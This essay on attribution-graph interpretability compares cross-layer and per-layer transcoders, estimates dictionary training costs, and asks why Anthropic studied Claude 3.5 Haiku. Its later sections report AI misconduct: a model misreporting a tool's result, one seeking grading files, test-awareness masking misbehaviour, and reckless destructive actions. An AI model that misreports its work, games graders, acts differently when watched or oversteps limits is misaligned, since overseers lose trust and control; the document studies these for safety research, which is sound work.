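They built a tiny network by hand so that they knew its true mechanism. It has two MLP layers and four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which is either +1 or −1. It has to detect when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

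$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum inside is 2 − 1 = 1 if both pairs differ, and 0 or less otherwise. The network therefore needs two steps, and cutting the connection between the layers stops it from computing the answer.

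With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph from this CLT would show one step from the inputs to the answer. PLTs trained on the same network found the real second step, because a PLT feature can write only to its own layer's output.

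The CLT learned the shortcut because making an active feature write to more layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features in those layers. The penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with vectors of equal length $d$, the joined length is $d\sqrt{N}$. For four layers, that is $2d$, whereas four separate features would have a total length of $4d$. A Top-K rule counts only active features, so the extra decoder vectors add nothing to that count.

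One objection is that a shallow replacement for a deep computation usually needs far more features, which ought to favour the true steps. In a toy network with only 16 possible inputs, a lookup table is unusually easy to learn. To find out whether the same thing happens in language models, Lange and colleagues made three comparisons:

- In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. PLTs that they trained jointly in the same way had similar numbers in every layer.
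- In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contributions to the most likely token in the CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers. In the PLT graphs, they were spread about evenly over the layers.
- Also in Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder gave different explanations of how the model completes a memorised software licence. The licence lists things that a user may do, and the next word is "sell".

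In the licence example, the PLT graph includes features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in many kinds of text. When the researchers suppressed them, Gemma predicted "selling" instead. The features had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented, so they aren't just part of Gemma's memory of the real one. The CLT graph had no counterpart to them and made the completion look like pure memorisation.

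This is good evidence that the CLT missed something that can affect Gemma's answer. It doesn't show how often CLTs skip steps in language models, because nobody knows the true circuits. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the CLT could be right and the PLTs could be adding steps that don't exist. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different teams, so not every difference between their graphs comes from their design.

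Later results on Qwen3-8B are mixed. Zhuo and colleagues found that both their own CLT and one with JumpReLU, the activation function Anthropic used, had the most active features in layer 16 of 36, so the first layer doesn't always dominate as it did in GPT-2. But the early layers had more active features than their low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer of Zhuo's CLT averaged fewer than one active feature per token. Features from earlier layers were reconstructing part of the last layers' output, as Lange and colleagues would expect. These counts can't show whether any real step is missing.

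Anthropic acknowledged the basic risk from the start. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that a CLT has a different causal structure from the original model, and gave the Copenhagen prompt as an example. They also warned that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different mechanism from the model's. They hoped to reduce the risk by training on varied text and by making the CLT match every layer, not only the final output. In the toy network, however, the CLT skipped a step even though it matched both layers.

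Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the 2026 argument. Its earlier perturbation test provides a partial answer, because PLTs were about as faithful as CLTs on that measure and their errors grew slightly faster over several layers. But the test measures how the models respond to a change, not whether steps are missing.

The argument affects some Haiku findings more than others. A CLT that tends to skip steps would be more likely to omit the Texas features than to add them falsely, so the intermediate step in the Dallas graph remains credible. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since a CLT could produce such a link by merging the two steps. The same doubt applies to any CLT graph in which a model appears to have memorised an answer.

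### Can better tools fix these problems?

Anthropic has made the most progress on attention. Kamath and colleagues split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, and also worked out how much of each graph edge passes through each attention head. The second step is difficult with transcoders because an edge can span many layers, and the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. They solved this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge spans only one layer.

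With this method, they returned to three Haiku prompts that the original graphs had failed to explain:

- On the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads look both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from using the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name, Haiku predicted other common names for aunts.
- On the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed Haiku's choice.
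- On the French prompt about the opposite of "petit", features for opposites help determine where the heads attend. Suppressing them made Haiku suggest synonyms of "small", such as "faible".

These explanations are much better but still have gaps. Error nodes hide most of how Haiku recognises 1945 as the correct answer. The method also has no automatic way to find the features that stop a head from attending somewhere else. And because the autoencoder features don't replace the MLP layers, influences through those layers are no longer linear. We may therefore be able to infer even less from an edge about other prompts. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried built up so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

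In August 2025, the joint review said that nobody had yet reproduced attention tracing on an open model. Lin and colleagues have since done so for Qwen3 1.7B by adding OpenMOSS's attention features to its graphs on Neuronpedia. Outside researchers don't yet have the same tools for the larger open models.

Other proposals would change the layer that replaces the MLP. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a sparse mixture of linear transforms, in which each active unit transforms its input linearly instead of writing a fixed vector. One unit might then cover related cases that a transcoder splits into many features. It might also preserve more of the geometry that transcoders break up in arithmetic. The joint review also listed this approach as not yet reproduced on open models, and none of the open dictionaries described earlier uses it.

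Researchers could also train transcoders to be faithful. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty when the transcoder's derivatives differ from those of the original layer. A derivative measures how the output responds to a small change in the input, so this would directly train the transcoder on something close to what Anthropic's perturbation test measures. Lange and colleagues suggest discouraging skipped steps by penalising a feature's decoder vectors separately for each layer, or by letting a feature write only to the next few layers, but they had not systematically tested either idea.

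The CLT from Zhuo and colleagues, whose weights are public, is a more modest improvement. It gives each token a fixed total number of active features, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. Its average replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every layer had the same number. This method reduces the share of error nodes but doesn't remove the incentive to skip steps, because training still does little to discourage extra decoder vectors.

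Some researchers avoid transcoders and draw graphs from the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for Llama. A graph that includes every neuron has a replacement score of 1, because nothing has to be reconstructed, but it is too crowded to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares the two kinds of graph on 30 prompts, keeping only the most important neurons. With 10 to 100 active units, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but transcoders with a Top-K rule did not. Transcoders therefore don't always explain more than the model's own neurons.

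A more radical option is to train a model that is easier to understand from the start. OpenAI has trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each part connects to few others, and Neuronpedia now has a viewer for one that writes Python code. Researchers still have to prune such a model to find the circuit for a task, which can also mislead them. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces OpenAI's main results on three language tasks and gives four lines of evidence that the pruned circuits don't work the way the full model does.

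## Why did Anthropic study a mid-sized model?

Neither of the two 2025 papers explains why Anthropic chose Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most likely reason is a compromise between capability and cost. Haiku could show behaviour that the research model 18L couldn't, partly because Haiku had been finetuned. A dictionary for a larger Claude model would have cost more to train and might have captured less of the model's activity. By February 2026, though, Anthropic was drawing attribution graphs for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the top of its range.

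### What did Anthropic say about the choice?

Anthropic has not published Haiku's parameter count, so "mid-sized" is a loose description. It means only that Haiku is larger than the research model 18L, which Ameisen and colleagues call the smaller of their two models, and sits below Sonnet and Opus as the inexpensive model in Anthropic's commercial range.

Lindsey and colleagues call Haiku both a "lightweight production model" and a "frontier model". Both labels fit if "lightweight" compares Haiku with Anthropic's other models and "frontier" refers to recent commercial models in general. But Haiku was not Anthropic's most capable model when the papers appeared. When it announced them, Anthropic mentioned the recently released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason in writing for extended periods before answering.

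The papers come closest to giving a reason when they describe what is new about the work. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that others had already explored many of the same behaviours, but say their methods add insight "in the context of a frontier model". Ameisen and colleagues describe their work on 18L as groundwork for studying such a model. These statements explain why Anthropic moved from 18L to a larger model, but they don't explain why it chose Haiku over one larger still.

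In 2024, Templeton's team found features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is from the tier above Haiku. Anthropic then chose a model from the lower tier, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for circuit tracing. Circuit tracing needs a dictionary that covers every layer instead of a single point, which takes more compute. That is a plausible reason for choosing a smaller model, although Anthropic doesn't give it as one.

### What would a larger model have cost?

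Ameisen and colleagues didn't publish the cost of Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but they did estimate the cost of training CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. They expressed it in hours of work for one H100, an Nvidia GPU widely used for AI, running at 50% efficiency:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Arithmetic operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
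| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | Not published | Not published |

Training the CLT for the 9B model would take about 18 times as much compute as training the one for the 2B model. It has 2.5 times as many features and trains on 3 times as much text, which accounts for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of about 2.4 is because each feature takes more compute in a model with more layers and longer vectors.

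Haiku's CLT has 6 times as many features as the one for Gemma 2 9B and was trained on over 5 times as much text. If Haiku had the same number of layers and vector length as Gemma 2 9B, its CLT would have taken about 32 times as long to train, or roughly 123,000 H100 hours. That is about five days on 1,000 GPUs, or $370,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Haiku's real dimensions are unknown, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

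A company that trains frontier models could easily afford one such run, but research on a new method takes many. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for Haiku in a range of sizes, starting at 300,000 features. On a model several times as expensive, they would have had to try fewer designs or wait longer for results. Cost therefore probably mattered more because it limited experimentation than because it ruled out a larger model.

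CLTs grow quickly as models get deeper, because each feature needs a decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. In a 20-layer model, a feature in the first layer needs 20 decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer needs one, for an average of 10.5. In a 40-layer model, the average is 20.5. If the number of features per layer stays the same, the deeper model's CLT also has twice as many features, so the total number of decoder vectors almost quadruples.

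Deeper models also increase the traffic between GPUs. In Anthropic's set-up, each GPU stores some of the features and can compute only their contribution to the estimated MLP outputs. The GPUs must then exchange and add up these partial results. With a per-layer transcoder (PLT), they exchange results for one layer, but with a CLT they exchange results for every layer. This multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers, while each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise anyone training a CLT to spend more time optimising the network operations.

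Some of these computing requirements came from the software of the time. Most features are inactive on any given token, but Anthropic's code still did the arithmetic for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that skipping the inactive features could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. They also suspect that features could share most of their decoder parameters, which would make a CLT for a deep model much smaller.

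Training happens once for all the prompts that researchers later study, but each graph takes further computation and time to read. Drawing one requires many backward passes through the original model, and each pass takes longer in a larger model. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but that follow-up experiments take more time. A graph with more active features would probably take longer to read.

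Accuracy may have been another obstacle. Haiku's CLT is larger than 18L's but less accurate. If that trend continued, a CLT for Sonnet or Opus would have needed far more features to match the accuracy of Haiku's. This is a guess based on two models that differ in more than size, but it suggests a larger model would have been a risky choice for a first demonstration.

### Did the study need a larger model or a finetuned one?

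The reasons for moving on from 18L are clearer. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before their addition prompts because 18L does much better with it, while Haiku doesn't need it. 18L also gave "basketball" a probability of only 65% when completing the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. They say Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions, consistent with its greater capabilities.

Lindsey and colleagues link features that work across languages to a model's capabilities, and Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the reuse of addition features in other contexts "appears to have emerged with model scale".

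Comparing Haiku with 18L can't establish this, because Haiku is both larger and finetuned. Haiku's CLT was also trained on a mix of pretraining and finetuning text, while 18L's was trained only on pretraining text. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have to finetune 18L as an assistant, or repeat the Haiku studies on Haiku before finetuning.

The ten investigations provide some indirect evidence about why Anthropic chose Haiku. Four of them study behaviors that depend directly on finetuning: the refusals, the jailbreak, the default of declining to answer, and the hidden goal. These behaviors don't clearly depend on model size, since even the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. Haiku's production finetuning may still have been an advantage. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in earlier refusal studies, which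 would explain why they had to intervene further upstream to stop it from refusing. An outside researcher who finetuned a small model might not reproduce that training.

Four other investigations use text that a model could continue without finetuning: the Dallas prompt, the antonyms, the sums and the rhyming couplet. Smaller models can handle most of these. Gemma 2 2B can complete the Dallas prompt, and 18L can do the sums. Ameisen and colleagues also drew a graph of 18L for the same English antonym prompt.

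The claim that reuse of addition emerged with scale is harder to assess. Lindsey and colleagues don't report looking for such reuse in 18L. Llama 3.1 8B also reuses addition, so a model doesn't have to be very large to do it.

Planning is the best argument for a larger model, although size is only part of the explanation there and finetuning may be another part.

The medical cases and the written maths probably required both finetuning and scale, because the model had to follow instructions and know enough to attempt an answer. Anthropic needed a finetuned model for about half of its investigations, but the evidence that it needed one as large as Haiku comes mainly from the poems.

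### Has Anthropic traced larger models since?

Anthropic was still using Haiku in July 2025, when Kamath and colleagues tested their method for explaining attention on it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, listed attribution graphs among the tools the company had used to investigate the model before releasing it.

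These graphs used "weakly causal crosscoders", dictionaries that share features across layers, instead of the kind of dictionary used for Haiku's graphs. They also followed methods from the work on attention. Anthropic's description of the method gives no dictionary size or reconstruction error, so we can't compare the accuracy of these graphs with that of Haiku's.

In one case, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 a faulty tool that returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer was 491. Opus reported that the tool had returned 491. Some of the active features were related to deception, so the researchers wanted to know whether Opus was deliberately misleading the user.

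The attribution graph contained two competing paths, one from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result and a stronger one from an "ends in 91" feature on the user's question. Opus had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the correct number came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

The graph is useful here because it gives a specific alternative to the suspicion that the features had raised. It is less convincing as evidence about intent, because it explains where 491 came from but not why Opus presented the number as the tool's output. Features for deception and mistakes also became active just after Opus wrote 491, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model then recognised its report as misleading. Anthropic's account of this case includes no experiment that suppressed either path, so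 the explanation has been tested less than the main findings on Haiku.

The second case came from training. Opus repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, with increasingly agitated comments about its mistake. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded Opus for writing 48. The researchers used the graph to trace "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while Opus read the problem. This supports the explanation that Opus had memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its correct calculation.

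Anthropic also returned to the carrot poem with a different tool, an activation oracle, which is a copy of a model finetuned to describe the model's internal activity in words. When the researchers applied one to Opus 4.6's activity at the newline after "grab it", the oracle predicted an ending about a rabbit. Haiku's "rabbit" features are active at the same position. But the oracle is a language model, and it could have inferred "rabbit" from information about a carrot. Even if Opus represents the word there, the result doesn't show that Opus uses it to write the line.

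Attribution graphs have not become Anthropic's standard tool for large models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic lists the methods it used repeatedly to analyse the model's internal activity. These include sparse autoencoder features, several ways of steering the model, and written descriptions like those from the activation oracle, but not attribution graphs.

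The company used the autoencoder features to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched for files that specified how its work would be graded. The autoencoder covers a single middle layer, so training it takes much less compute than training a dictionary for the whole model, and researchers can apply it to many long transcripts without building a graph for each. They can use tools like this to find suspicious episodes in a large model, then use attribution graphs to help explain a few of them, as they did with the faulty tool.

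### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic has defended building frontier models partly by arguing that safety research needs access to them. Critics could point out that its best-known circuit-tracing results came from its cheapest tier of commercial models. Many of the mechanisms also have close counterparts in open models that anyone can download.

The method's development also supports the critics. Ameisen and colleagues worked out most of it on 18L, while Dunefsky's group, Goodfire, and a team including Lindsey and Ameisen used small open models. A hand-built toy network was more useful than a frontier model for showing that CLTs can skip steps, because nobody knows a frontier model's true mechanisms.

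Outsiders also can't repeat the interventions on Haiku or Opus, so a small open model can be better than a frontier model for testing whether a method works.

The best argument against studying only small models is that some safety problems depend on abilities they lack, such as recognising a safety test. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude models pairs of conversations and asked which one was a test. Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed one internal representation related to being tested, Opus 4.6 misbehaved moderately more often in automated audits. Suppressing random directions had a much smaller effect.

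That result suggests that ordinary tests may make Opus look somewhat safer than it is. Researchers could hardly have measured this in a model that rarely distinguishes tests from real use. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. To study behaviour like that, researchers likewise need a model that can carry out complex tasks on its own.

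Findings from small models may also not apply to larger ones. Gemma 3 27B relies on the newline for its rhymes, but Gemma 3 12B doesn't, so researchers who studied only the smaller model would have reached the wrong conclusion about the larger one. If mechanisms become harder to guess as models improve, as Lindsey and colleagues expect, developers will have to examine each important model directly, even if researchers developed the tools on smaller ones.

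This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but it doesn't follow that those researchers have to work for a company that builds them. A developer could let outside researchers run interventions on its models without publishing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute already tests some Claude models before release, although its work on Opus 4.6 examined the model's behaviour and lasted only three working days.

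Answer thrashing is the strongest example for doing the research inside a developer. Anthropic noticed it in training transcripts but did not see it in ordinary trial use, so a researcher with access only to the finished Opus 4.6 would probably have missed it. Outsiders could now try to reproduce it by training an open model on problems with wrong answer keys, then use attribution graphs to look for a counterpart of the "say 48" feature.
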